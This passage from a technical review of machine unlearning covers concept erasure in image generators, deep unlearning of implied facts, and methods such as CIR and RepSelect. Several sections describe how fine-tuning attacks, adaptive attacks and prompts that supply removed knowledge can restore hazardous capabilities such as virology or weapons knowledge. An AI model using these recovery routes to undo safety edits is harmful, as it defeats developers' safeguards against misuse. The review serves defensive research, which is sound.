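The minimum-displacement assumption requires an edit to move donkey prompts whose activations fall in the horse region. That is most of what the theorem is supposed to establish, and only the number of such prompts remains to be proved. For prompts that used to produce horses, the assumption adds nothing, because smoothness already forces the edit to move them.

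Smoothness can't replace the assumption. If the original model draws a horse for some donkey prompt with probability *h*, erasure has to lower that probability to ε, so smoothness forces a displacement of at least (*h* − ε)/*L*. When *h* is close to 1, the prompt was already producing horses, and any edit that forbids horses must change its output. But if a prompt reliably produces only donkeys, *h* is close to 0 and smoothness doesn't force the edit to move the prompt, so this argument doesn't show that erasure must damage it.

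In the experiments, many of the "neighbours" are examples of the target. The neighbours of "dog" were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. A model that can never draw a dog can't draw a labrador, so that loss is part of the request, not collateral damage. The neighbours of "horse" included mare, pony and stallion, which individually covered 78%, 72% and 66% of the horse samples. Donkey, zebra and mule, which are different animals, covered 41%, 30% and 22%. Horses and donkeys do overlap, but the headline figure of 0.81 exaggerates how much knowledge outside the target is at risk. It is also unlikely to be a coincidence that dog, whose neighbours are all dogs, had both the highest overlap and the worst preservation.

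### From volume to probability

The last step of the proof requires a share of prompts, but κ is a share of volume. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues therefore add the assumption that at least a share κ of the prompts about other concepts fall in the overlap. They say this holds when the activations for each concept are spread about evenly over its region.

The theorem's average gives equal weight to every concept except the target. In the experiments' vocabulary of 65 concepts, "horse" had seven neighbours among the other 64, and Wang and colleagues report that its overlap with the rest is negligible. If so, at most 7 in 64 prompts (11%) could fall in the overlap, but the proof requires at least 81%.

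Averaging only over the neighbours, as the displacement measurements do, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a laboratory protocol occupies a tiny region entirely inside the much larger region for virology. Then κ = 1, the highest possible value, but hardly any virology prompts come near the protocol, so the average damage to virology could be very small.

Replacing κ with the actual share of legitimate prompts in the overlap would repair this step. The theorem would then be less striking, because it would only establish that an edit that must move everything in a region must also move any legitimate prompts there.

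### Can another layer tell the concepts apart?

Overlap depends heavily on the step, layer and model component examined. Castle's estimated overlap was 0.77 at step 10 of the drawing process, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40. At one of the later layers, it was zero. Wang and colleagues also examined T5, the component that reads the prompt in a newer image generator called FLUX, and found no overlap for any of the five original targets.

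An edit could use such a layer to recognise horse prompts and redirect them without changing the activations for donkey prompts at any layer, including those where the two concepts overlap. Whenever a model draws a horse for one prompt and a donkey for another from the same starting noise, its calculations must differ somewhere, and an edit can in principle exploit that difference.

The difference may be hard to use in practice. The T5 measurement compared prompts that differed only in the concept's name, so it doesn't show that T5 separates donkeys from racetracks and jockeys, and prompts about those also produce images of horses. Existing methods don't necessarily use the separation either. Wang and colleagues erased dog, cat and castle from FLUX with ESD, which in their experiment edited attention weights in the image-generating network. Only 36% to 41% of the neighbouring concepts survived,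 although T5 had separated all three erased concepts from their neighbours.

Redirecting horse prompts is also suppression. The model's ability to draw horses would still be in its weights, and someone with access to the weights could remove the redirection. The theorem doesn't distinguish suppression from removal, because it concerns only what the edited model draws. A proof that removing the knowledge itself must do damage would have to involve the weights the model uses to draw both horses and donkeys.

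### Moved activations and lost abilities

In the theorem, damage means displacement of a concept's representation, but a model can still draw a good palace after its representation of one has changed. When Wang and colleagues erased "castle", ESD moved the activations of neighbouring concepts by an average of 128.4 but preserved 83% of those concepts, while STEREO moved the activations by only 75.9 and preserved 32%. The direction of the change evidently matters as well as its size. Smoothness limits how much ability a small displacement can destroy, but it doesn't imply that a large displacement destroys any. The theorem therefore gives no minimum for the loss of ability, which is the damage a developer cares about.

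The theorem and the experiments also leave out relearning. If resisting prompts requires some minimum damage to other knowledge, then resisting both prompts and retraining requires at least that much. But the tradeoff thesis also requires that resisting retraining cause further damage, and the theorem doesn't address this.

Wang and colleagues also have not tested the argument on language models. They suggest that similar limits may apply there, but that someone would first have to define what counts as a concept and what counts as preserving it. In their experiments, thirteen quite different methods, some built to protect neighbouring concepts, each fell short on at least one aim when results were averaged over the five targets. This is useful evidence about current methods for image generators, and it fits the weak form of the tradeoff thesis better than the strong one.

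### Limits that come from information

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves a limit on unlearning that doesn't depend on the geometry of activations. It considers a developer who has the trained model and the forget set but no longer has the retain data. Different training sets might lead to nearly the same model, yet retraining after the same deletion could give a different result for each. The developer can't tell which result to aim for, so in general no algorithm can both imitate retraining closely and produce a useful model. The exception is a model that has memorised its training data, because the developer could then recover the retain set from it. This limit comes from missing data and could arise even if the forget and retain sets had nothing in common.

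*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) comes closer to the question of selectivity. It concerns stored representations, such as a list of vectors for English words, from which someone wants to erase a concept such as gender. Let *X* be the original representation, *A* the concept, and *Z* the representation after erasure. The mutual information *I*(*Z*;*X*) is the number of bits that *Z* reveals about *X*, and the conditional entropy *H*(*X*|*A*) is the number of bits of uncertainty about *X* that remain for someone who knows *A*. Erasure is perfect when *I*(*Z*;*A*) = 0. In that case,

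$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;X\mid A) \le H(X\mid A).$$

The equality holds because *Z* is computed from *X* alone and reveals nothing about *A*. The inequality holds because *Z* can't resolve more uncertainty about *X* than there is.

Suppose that a dataset contains only the words "king", "queen", "actor" and "actress", all equally likely. Identifying a word takes two bits, one for gender and one for occupation. An erasure function could map "king" and "queen" to one vector and "actor" and "actress" to another. This perfectly erases the bit about gender, as the user wanted, and preserves the whole bit about occupation, which is the maximum that the bound allows.

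The proof assumes a finite number of representations, each belonging to only one group. The paper's construction reaches the bound if the groups' members can be paired so that the groups' probability distributions match, as they do for the two genders in the example. Suppose that half the men in a dataset are actors but only a quarter of the women are. Because occupation is then correlated with gender, anyone who could still read the occupation perfectly would have a clue to the gender. Any method that erases gender perfectly must therefore also remove some information about occupation.

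The experiments also show that comparing existing methods can make the tradeoff look more severe than it is. On artificial data, earlier linear methods preserved most of the information but leaked the concept, while earlier nonlinear methods erased the concept but lost much of the other information. The new erasure function removed the concept completely and, where the groups matched, kept as much information as theoretically possible.

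In practice, the damage from erasing a concept seems to depend on the representation. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) gradually remove a concept and track how much useful information is lost. Their method preserved more of this information in representations from more capable models, which keep different attributes better separated. This agrees with Wybitul and colleagues' finding that the same unlearning method does less damage in a less entangled model.

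Neither of these studies of stored representations shows that lasting removal from a language model must damage knowledge that shares its representations. Perfectly erased vectors no longer contain the concept, so no amount of training on them alone can recover it, but someone who receives a language model can still train it on new text about the subject.

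## Can a fact be removed while the facts that imply it stay?

If every fact in a model had its own weights instead of sharing representations with others, a developer could delete one without damaging the rest. Deep unlearning would still remove more than the target fact, because it also requires deleting some of the facts that imply the target.

### Every route to the fact

Wu and colleagues treat a model's knowledge as a set of facts *K*, each linking two things by a relation, as in "Camila's husband is Xavier". A set of rules *R* determines which facts follow from which. The deductive closure Ω(*K*, *R*) contains *K* and everything that anyone could derive from it by applying the rules repeatedly. If an edit removes the facts in *U*, it deeply unlearns a target fact *k* when

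$$k \notin \Omega(K\setminus U,\,R).$$

In the invented family, the fact to remove, *k*, is "Camila's child is Wyatt". A husband's child is also his wife's under the rules, so removing *k* also requires removing either Camila's marriage to Xavier or the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father.

The target can usually be deduced in other ways too. "Wyatt's mother is Camila" implies *k* by itself, so it must always be removed. If the model retains the facts that Wyatt has a sister and that she is Camila's child, one of those must also be removed. The deleted facts, like the target, must not be deducible from what remains. Deleting "Camila's husband is Xavier" doesn't help if the model retains "Xavier's wife is Camila". Wu and colleagues found that deeply unlearning a single fact could require removing more than ten.

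### Choosing what to lose

A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose deletion prevents the target from being deduced, where restoring any one of them would make it deducible again. A minimal set isn't necessarily the smallest possible, and a target can have many minimal sets. One might include the marriage and another Wyatt's paternity.

Wu and colleagues find these minimal sets with an algorithm that picks a random fact to delete from each route, does the same for the routes to every fact it has picked, and then restores any fact whose deletion was unnecessary. Repeating this with different random choices gave between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts in their data. A developer can choose the set whose loss affects users least. If people often ask about the marriage but hardly ever about Wyatt's father, the developer should delete the fact that identifies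 his father.

If a target follows from facts worth keeping, no edit can make it unrecoverable while keeping all of those facts. This holds for any network, and even for a system that stores the target in a separate network from everything else. How much else must be removed depends on the target. A randomly chosen birthday follows from nothing else the model knows, so removing it doesn't logically require removing anything else. Logic alone therefore can't establish the strong form of the tradeoff thesis, which covers every target.

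### One fact from an invented family

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested deep unlearning with a dataset about 100 fictitious people, which contained 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts such as jobs and birthplaces, and 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on these facts. They then used four methods to try to remove 55 of the family relationships, one at a time. The first two methods were gradient ascent and NPO. The third subtracts the change in weights that comes from overtraining a copy of the model on the target fact, and the fourth lowers the probability of words that such a copy makes more likely.

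Recall is the share of a minimal set that the edit removed, calculated for whichever minimal set it covered best. Accuracy is the share of all facts outside that set that the model still knew. No method reached 80% on both measures with any model. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, keeping 77% of the other facts when it removed at least 80% of a minimal set. When gradient ascent had to remove only the target fact, it did so with little loss of other facts.

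The loss of more than 20% was among facts that the developer had no logical reason to delete. A dozen deletions would be less than 2% of the 700 facts, and the accuracy score excludes deletions in the chosen set anyway. Family relationships were lost most often. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family ones.

Even 80% recall is a lenient threshold. The target fact stops being deducible only when every fact in a minimal set is removed, so an edit that removed four fifths of the set and nothing else would leave the target fact deducible.

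### Cutting the paths

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) first choose which supporting facts to delete, then begin unlearning. Their method, DUMIC, starts from the subject of the target fact and prompts the model for related facts, then for facts related to those, to find paths to the target's object. It also reads likely names from the model's intermediate activations, which finds people and places missing from the model's answers. A second language model checks whether each path supports the target.

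DUMIC then looks for a minimum cut, the cheapest set of facts that breaks every path it has found:

$$C^{*}\in\arg\min_{C}\sum_{t\in C}u(t),$$

where *C* ranges over the sets that break every path and *u*(*t*) is the model's confidence in fact *t*. An ordinary unlearning method then removes the target and the cut together. Confidence is only a rough stand-in for value, since a model can be very sure of something nobody needs.

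Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 facts about Harry Potter characters. If unlearning removes the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, a model can still infer it from the fact that Arthur is the father of both. The table shows results for NPO with a retain term. The first number in each cell is how far unlearning weakened the paths from other facts to the removed one, where 1 means that it broke all of them. The second is the share of the model's answers about nearby facts that unlearning left unchanged.

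| Facts removed | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 / 0.95 | 0.39 / 0.93 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 0.20 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.58 / 0.84 |

On Qwen, the cut achieved most of the effect of deleting all the supporting facts while changing far fewer nearby answers. However, this advantage depended on the unlearning method. With plain gradient ascent on the same model, the cut left 75% of nearby answers unchanged, only slightly more than the 71% left unchanged by deleting all the supporting facts.

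The path score is an average, but an attacker needs only one intact path. DUMIC can cut only the paths it finds, and on Gemma it found 1,376 valid paths, about half as many as a search of a reference graph built from the books. The method was also less effective when removing more targets. On Qwen, the average score over five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

### Protecting the neighbours instead

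By contrast, NEDS, the method in *GONE*, trains the model to keep ten closely related facts as anchors while using NPO to make the target less likely. The training questions ask for the target directly, but the test questions also approach it in reverse or through a chain of up to three facts.

On Llama 3 8B, NEDS scored 1.00 for forgetting on direct questions, 1.00 on multi-step questions and 0.73 on reversed questions, where 1 means the answers had no overlap with the correct ones. NPO alone scored 0.64, 0.41 and 0.21 on the same three types. On facts the model was supposed to keep, overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.73 before unlearning to 0.70 after NEDS, but rose to 0.94 after NPO, so the measure presumably reflects how the model words its answers as well as what it knows.

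The target may still be deducible after NEDS, even though NEDS seems to keep the neighbouring facts and block the inference. A model can know two facts but fail to combine them when asked a multi-step question, so an attacker could ask for each fact separately and do the last step alone. The retention score can't rule this out, because the benchmark's designers chose retained facts more than three steps from the target, with no path of inference leading back to it. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the facts that imply the target survived.

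### Inference without fixed rules

Even the rule about Camila and Xavier fails in families with stepchildren, so outside an invented world, the two remaining facts would make it likely, but not certain, that Wyatt is Camila's child.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* accounts for uncertain inference by using a language model to rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly the remaining facts support the target fact. The experiments covered 200 real facts for each of two models. In most settings, measured forgetting fell by at least 20% when the measure included the supporting facts. In one case, a model had apparently forgotten that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The rating model inferred this from two other facts, that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because a company can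 own a building that somebody else designed. When inference is uncertain, a developer has to decide how much supporting evidence can remain, and a stricter limit means deleting more.

How well unlearning works also depends on the kind of reasoning a question requires. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that use a forgotten fact in six kinds of reasoning. On Llama 3.1 8B, the weight-subtraction method lowered accuracy by 64% on questions that chain two facts together, but by only 28% on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence to a false premise. Other methods were weakest on different kinds of questions, so a test can't rely on only one kind. But some of the answers are easy to guess. A model that has forgotten that someone was a French citizen may still guess the right continent because there are few to choose from.

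Scientific know-how resembles the family example even less. Deductive closure includes everything that follows from a set of facts, however long the derivation, but a person who knows the axioms of arithmetic doesn't know every theorem. Similarly, getting from general virology to a working protocol for reconstructing a virus takes skill, time and often experiments. A model that keeps the general knowledge may be unable to work out the protocol, and so may its user. For targets like this, the closure can include far more than an attacker could recover.

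A fixed list of rules can also miss ways of recovering a capability. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that has lost one route for synthesising a dangerous chemical might find another that starts from different materials. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a model retrained without one person's records. Given that person's address and demographic details, the model might still infer their health from what it learned about similar people. Nobody could list a minimal deletion set for such a target, because the inference depends slightly on each of a great many examples.

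Developers then have to guess where to stop deleting. Bogen and colleagues use the example of Spider-Man. Deleting every copyrighted picture of him would leave photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders, human figures, and the colours red and blue might stop a model from drawing him, but it would also remove an absurd amount of other material.

### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

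A user can also supply removed knowledge in the prompt. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that defines a tiger as a big, striped cat and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. A developer removes the concept of a tiger completely but keeps "big" and "striped", since the model needs them for zebras. If a user then describes a tiger in the prompt, the model can reason about tigers again, which the paper calls ununlearning. A filtered reference model that had never encountered a tiger could also reason about tigers from that description. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to prevent forbidden uses will also need to filter prompts and responses. Such filters don't help once the weights are public.

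Their paper presents an argument without experiments, and the argument is stronger when the missing knowledge is easy for a user to supply. In their other example, the model has lost the word "bomb" but retains its knowledge of chemistry, so a user who describes what a bomb does may get the model to produce a recipe, which is the hard part. In the virology protocol, the hard part is the deleted steps. Someone who could type them all into the prompt would already have most of what the developer wanted to withhold, though a user with only some of the steps might still get useful help with the rest.

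A developer who removes private or copyrighted material from a model may still want the model to use that material when a user supplies it. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, give the example of a person who has their records removed but later pastes them into a prompt and asks a question about them. They tested six unlearning methods on TOFU's fictitious authors, putting the forgotten answer in the prompt. All six made the models worse at using it. RMU models scored 0.00 and 0.05 out of 1, and one of them repeated a meaningless syllable.

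Peng and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that keeps the model's responses close to the original model's whenever the prompt contains the answer. With RMU, this raised scores on those prompts to 0.99 and 0.97, while scores on prompts without the answer rose only from 0.00 to 0.01. With NPO, scores on prompts without the answer rose by 0.06, so the added term brought back a little of the forgotten material.

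RMU's failure to read the supplied answer is damage when judged against a filtered reference model, which could read it. A developer removing weapons knowledge might accept that damage as protection against ununlearning, but the same failure would affect a doctor who pastes in a virology paper and asks for a summary.

### Deduction and retraining

Deducing a fact doesn't require training the model, so an edit can block deduction without resisting relearning. For example, the edit might only suppress a minimal set of facts, and fine-tuning could then restore them all. DUMIC deletes facts using gradient ascent, NPO and their variants, and other researchers have often reversed the effects of these methods with brief training. DUMIC's main experiments include no relearning attack, so they don't show whether removing the supporting facts slows recovery.

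Consider a filtered reference model trained on everything about an invented family except that Camila's child is Wyatt. It has no suppressed copy of that fact for fine-tuning to revive, but it fails the test of deep unlearning because the other facts imply the missing one. By contrast, no other fact implies a random birthday, so a model passes the test as soon as it stops giving the date. Yet Deeb and Roger recovered forgotten birthdays by retraining a model on other people's birthdays, which imply nothing about the missing ones.

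## Can more selective edits also be more robust?

If training on other people's birthdays brings back one that a model has unlearned, the edit probably damaged something that all the birthday sentences share, and the new training repairs it. Sondej and Yang think most unlearning fails this way. If they are right, an edit that leaves shared representations alone should do less damage and last longer. Methods built on this idea provide some of the best evidence against the tradeoff thesis, although they have their own tradeoff frontier.

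### The 0.1% threshold

In 2025, Sondej and Yang ran unlearning 50 times and followed each run with the same fine-tuning attack. They split each run at the point where the retain loss had risen 0.1% above its starting value. Forgetting from before that point survived the attack, but the attack could usually reverse the rest. For example, if accuracy on the WMDP questions had fallen from 60% to 45% by that point and then to 30%, the attack might raise it back to 45% but no higher.

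Sondej and Yang use this pattern to explain why Deeb and Roger, who allowed 5% disruption, found almost no lasting removal. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Deeb and Roger limited the fall in accuracy on retained facts, while Sondej and Yang limited the rise in loss. But a 0.1% rise in loss is too small to change many answers, so Sondej and Yang's limit was probably much stricter.

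The exact figure deserves less weight than the pattern. Sondej and Yang found it by trial and error, choosing the highest threshold at which the pattern held in their runs, and other experiments contain exceptions. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports one in which RMU combined with CIR raised a model's loss on Wikipedia text by 10% while removing the dates of historical events. Retraining on other dates then raised accuracy only from 30.7% to 37.4%, compared with 68.4% before the removal.

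The pattern also doesn't establish that disruption makes forgetting fragile. A method might first remove what is separate from the retained knowledge, and damage shared representations only once nothing separate is left. The threshold would then mark how much the method can remove without that damage, and the tradeoff thesis could still hold past that point.

### What different facts have in common

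Sondej and Yang compared the weight changes that would make a small Llama model forget different facts. The change for "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the change for "The capital of Spain is Madrid", where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. It had a similarity of at most 0.10 with the changes for facts about which element salt or diamond contains.

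The form of the gradient explains this overlap. For one matrix of weights in an MLP, the gradient is a sum over tokens,

$$G=\sum_t \mathbf g_t\,\mathbf a_t^{\top},$$

where **a**_t is the activation that enters the matrix at token *t*, and **g**_t, the output gradient, describes how the loss responds to the matrix's output there. Adding a multiple of *G* to the weights changes the output for any other activation **x** in proportion to

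$$\sum_t \mathbf g_t\,(\mathbf a_t\cdot\mathbf x).$$

An edit therefore affects every text whose activations resemble those of the forget set, and the activations for the French and Spanish sentences are nearly identical.

Before making the edit, CIR removes what the forget set's activations have in common, and does the same for the output gradients. For each, it finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, then subtracts every vector's components along those directions and along the mean. Sondej and Yang removed 24 directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients. They assume that a representation common to many forget-set sentences isn't specific to any one dangerous fact.

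Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. The forget set consisted of three short sentences about each fact. They stopped CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Within that limit, neither of two older methods lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so they allowed those methods a 3% rise. CIR still reduced accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the better of them on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. These ratios exaggerate the difference because the older methods' reductions were close to zero. Letting CIR disrupt the model ten times as much added very little robustness, which is perhaps more informative than the ratios.

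### Where edits and attacks overlap

Sondej and colleagues developed the idea further in RepSelect. They ranked the directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations by how much the forget set varied along them. The top directions corresponded to words such as "virus", "RNA" and "the". In a smaller Llama model, directions far down the ranking responded to details such as a reverse-genetics system for one strain of rotavirus.

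They report that the top 50 directions account for 36.4% of the retain set's variance in the larger model, but their breakdown for the same layer gives only 14.4% for the top 100. The two figures would be consistent if the 36.4% were a share of the variance within the 400 directions they analysed, since the top 50 would then account for about 10% of the total. However, that reading doesn't fit their figures for a second model, Qwen3.5-9B.

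They then simulated a fine-tuning attack and measured which directions it changed. Within the directions analysed, 34% of the attacker's update fell in the top 50. The share was 33% to 41% for four older unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect. An update spread evenly over 400 directions would put 12.5% in the top 50. So the older methods and the attack both change these 50 directions disproportionately, but about two thirds of the attacker's update falls outside them.

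Sondej and colleagues call the low-variance directions specific to the forget set, but compared with ordinary biology text, the top directions are the most characteristic of the hazardous text. The forget set's share of variance is 4.3 times the retain set's along the top ten directions, and only 1.4 times along those ranked 300 to 400. A better argument for avoiding the top directions is that ordinary text also varies a good deal along them, so editing them does more damage.

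When Sondej and colleagues restricted the edit to one band of directions at a time, editing lower-variance bands generally made the model forget more, and the attack reversed less of that forgetting. On one combination of model and dataset, editing higher-variance bands caused more forgetting at first, but that forgetting was easier to reverse.

### How RepSelect changes the update

RepSelect applies singular value decomposition to the gradient of each MLP matrix, which rewrites it as

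$$G=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathbf u_i\mathbf v_i^{\top}.$$

Here **v**_i is a direction in the input, **u**_i is the direction in which the output changes, and the singular value λ_i is the strength of the link between them. RepSelect damps each activation **a** along the *k* strongest directions, where *k* is normally 512:

$$\mathbf a'=\mathbf a-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\Big)(\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf v_i)\,\mathbf v_i.$$

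The formula multiplies the component along **v**_i by λ_min/λ_i, where λ_min is the smallest of the *k* singular values, so it almost eliminates the strongest directions and leaves the weakest unchanged. RepSelect damps the output gradients along the **u**_i in the same way.

Suppose a gradient has only two directions. One responds to viruses in general and has a singular value of 10, and the other responds to a particular laboratory strain and has a singular value of 1. Damping the activations divides the virus direction's singular value by 10, and damping the output gradients divides it by 10 again, so it falls to 0.1 while the strain direction's singular value stays at 1.

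In this example, a sentence from the protocol has an activation of 1 along both directions, and a sentence about vaccines has 1 along the virus direction only. The table shows how far each version of the edit moves the matrix's output for each sentence.

| Edit | Strength along virus / strain | Change for protocol sentence | Change for vaccine sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 10 / 1 | 10.05 | 10 |
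| Damped | 0.1 / 1 | 1.005 | 0.1 |
| Damped, then multiplied by ten | 1 / 10 | 10.05 | 1 |

The last edit changes the protocol sentence as much as the ordinary gradient does, but has only a tenth of the effect on vaccines. The example assumes that vaccine texts never use the strain direction. If they do, the edit harms them ten times as much along that direction as before.

Sondej and colleagues also give a formula for how much of an attack reaches the edited directions. If the edit avoids the top *k* directions completely and the attacker's update is proportional to the forget gradient, the share of the attacker's squared update that lies outside those directions is

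$$\epsilon_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

For an edit confined to the strain direction, that share is 1/101, or about 1%. The assumption about the attacker is strong, though, because the gradient changes during fine-tuning.

RepSelect goes through the forget set once, adding up the gradients without changing the weights, then damps the total and applies it in a single step. The developer can rescale the stored update to any strength without repeating the calculation. Before computing the gradients, RepSelect trains a small temporary add-on (a LoRA adapter) on the forget set to bring out behaviour that would otherwise not appear. Leaving out the adapter made little difference on WMDP but reduced the improvement on the other datasets by 14% to 66%.

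Sondej and colleagues now recommend a variant that they didn't use in the main tests. It takes the directions from the retain set's gradient and divides by λ_i² instead of λ_i. λ_i² approximates the variance of the retained data along each direction, and dividing by that variance gives the small edit that raises the forget loss most for a given effect on retained data. In a comparison on Qwen3.5-9B where both versions divided by λ_i², taking the directions from the retain set lowered the answer probability after an attack from 37.5% to 23.8% for facts about famous people.

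### Fifteen comparisons

The main tests covered three models, including DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and five datasets. Three datasets contained facts, two of them WMDP's facts about biology and cybersecurity and the third facts about famous people. The other two contained tendencies, one to give advice on harming animals and one to flatter users. Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five older methods, including NPO and RMU, trying 30 settings of each method for every combination of model and dataset. Every method had to stop when the KL divergence on Wikipedia text reached 0.01. The attacker then fine-tuned the model for ten passes through related examples that excluded the test facts.

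The score is the average probability that the model gives each token of the correct or harmful answer. In all fifteen combinations, the reduction in this probability, measured after the attack, was larger with RepSelect than with the best older method, by a factor of 4 to 40 with a median of 10. The table shows the results for biology on Llama-3.1-8B, including some milder attacks.

| Test | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
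|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on other hazardous facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuning on general biology pages | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |

RepSelect's reduction after the main attack was 13.0 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for NPO. General web text, which had restored knowledge after RMU in earlier studies, restored almost nothing here. But NPO had barely removed anything before the attack, so the biology comparison mostly shows how little NPO can remove within such a tight limit. The animal abuse tests are better evidence about robustness, because the older methods matched RepSelect before the attack and lost nearly all of their effect after it.

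RepSelect also did well when the model had to write an answer. After the attack, the original Llama model's output contained 28.3% of the correct answer's words, compared with 25.2% for the best older method and 16.9% for RepSelect. A model that had never learned these facts would still produce some of the words by chance, but the tests don't show how many because they include no filtered reference model.

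MMLU scores stayed within 1% to 2% of the original models' scores. The reported scores for biology and animal abuse fell by at most half a percentage point.

### How large is a 13% reduction?

The ratios hide large differences in absolute effect. For advice on harming animals, RepSelect's reduction after the attack was only 13% of the original probability per token. Sondej and colleagues point out that such reductions compound. To produce a particular answer of 50 tokens, the model has to choose every one of them, so the probability of the whole answer falls to

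$$0.87^{50}\approx 0.001,$$

or about 0.1% of what it was.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to one exact wording. If the original model gave each token a probability of 0.2, it would produce that exact answer about once in 10³⁵ attempts, and a thousandfold reduction would make no practical difference. A model can give the same advice in many other ways. Someone would have to sample its answers and judge them to find out how often it still gives that advice.

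The absolute scores for this dataset are less encouraging. Before unlearning or any attack, Llama-3.1-8B gave the harmful answers a probability of 15.6% per token. After RepSelect and then fine-tuning, it gave them 17.8%, so the attacked model was slightly more likely to produce those answers than the original. RepSelect counts as an improvement because the same attack would have raised the original model's probability further. On biology, the probability stayed at about a quarter of its original level or less. The method therefore seems much better suited to removing facts than tendencies, which is consistent with Sondej and Yang's earlier warning that the representations behind a tendency can be common across many texts.

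A very low score can also be a problem. With five worked examples in the prompt, the original Llama model scored 51.7% on the biology questions, and the RepSelect model scored 0.1%. A model that had never learned the facts could probably score higher by guessing from its general knowledge of biology. RepSelect may therefore make the model avoid the right answers rather than forget them.

### More damage, more robustness

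Sondej and colleagues also varied the KL limit from 0.003 to 0.3 for biology on Llama-3.1-8B. RepSelect's answer probability after the attack fell from 7.7% at the tightest limit to 0.5% at the loosest. The older methods stayed above 11% at every limit. The original model scored 71.3% on MMLU in this test. After RepSelect, it scored between 68.7% and 70.4% at limits up to 0.03, but only 61.4% at 0.1 and 49.4% at 0.3.

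RepSelect far outperforms the older methods, but along its own frontier, more robustness still means less general ability. The tradeoff thesis predicts this once a developer has fixed a method's flaws. The result is also hard to reconcile with the 0.1% threshold, because the forgetting that RepSelect added at the loosest limits was disruptive and still lasted. However, the first gains in robustness reduce general ability very little. For this set of facts, RepSelect achieved most of the available robustness while losing one to three points on MMLU.

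### An attacker who knows the method

An attacker could study RepSelect and target the directions it edits. Sondej and colleagues simulated one who estimates those directions from related data and damps every fine-tuning step in the same way as RepSelect. On Llama's biology facts, this raised the answer probability from 1.7% to 2.3%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 3.3%. Another simulated attacker completely removed the 512 strongest directions from each step and tried three step sizes, but also recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning.

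These results rule out two obvious ways of exploiting the method, but we learn little about the best possible attack from an adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one. Both attacks were limited to directions where the training data provides only a weak signal. Neither gave the attacker more data, and for biology the attacker had 282 short sentences. The attack that copies RepSelect's damping was tested on only two models and two datasets, and the other was tested only on biology with Llama.

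### A test by another group

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* provides a separate test of CIR and proposes Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). MCU removes the strongest directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, whereas CIR removes them from the update. The experiments used Sondej and Yang's selection of WMDP questions and their MLP Breaking loss, which pushes each MLP's output away from its original value. The attacker retrained the model on 80% of the questions' facts, and the model was then tested on the rest, where guessing would score 25%.

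| Method | Biology: MMLU | Biology: after relearning | Cybersecurity: MMLU | Cybersecurity: after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 65.1% | 64.0% | 65.1% | 57.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 58.8% | 61.8% | 55.8% |
| With MCU | 60.3% | 57.5% | 60.4% | 52.0% |
| With CIR | 64.8% | 29.7% | 65.0% | 37.2% |
| With CIR and SAM | 64.9% | 31.4% | 65.3% | 28.5% |
| With CIR and MCU | 64.5% | 26.4% | 64.7% | 31.6% |

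Adding CIR greatly improved both selectivity and robustness, which supports Sondej and Yang's central claim. MCU achieved little by itself, but with CIR it lowered the score after relearning by another three to six points, though SAM did better on cybersecurity. The biology test portion had only about 29 questions, so MCU's extra gain there amounts to about one question, while CIR's amounts to about eight.

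CIR's benefit also depended on the loss function. With RMU, it almost eliminated the damage to MMLU on biology but barely improved robustness. Making an edit more selective by the usual measures is evidently not enough to make it robust.

The paper's controls do support focusing on strong directions. Removing the 32 strongest directions lowered the cybersecurity score to 31.6%, while removing 32 random ones left it at 37.6%, within half a point of the score with CIR alone.

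### Selective edits that do not last

Other researchers have restricted edits mainly to protect retained knowledge. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, remove from each forgetting step any part that lies in the space spanned by the retain examples' gradients. The remaining step Δθ satisfies

$$\nabla \ell_r(x)\cdot\Delta\theta = 0$$

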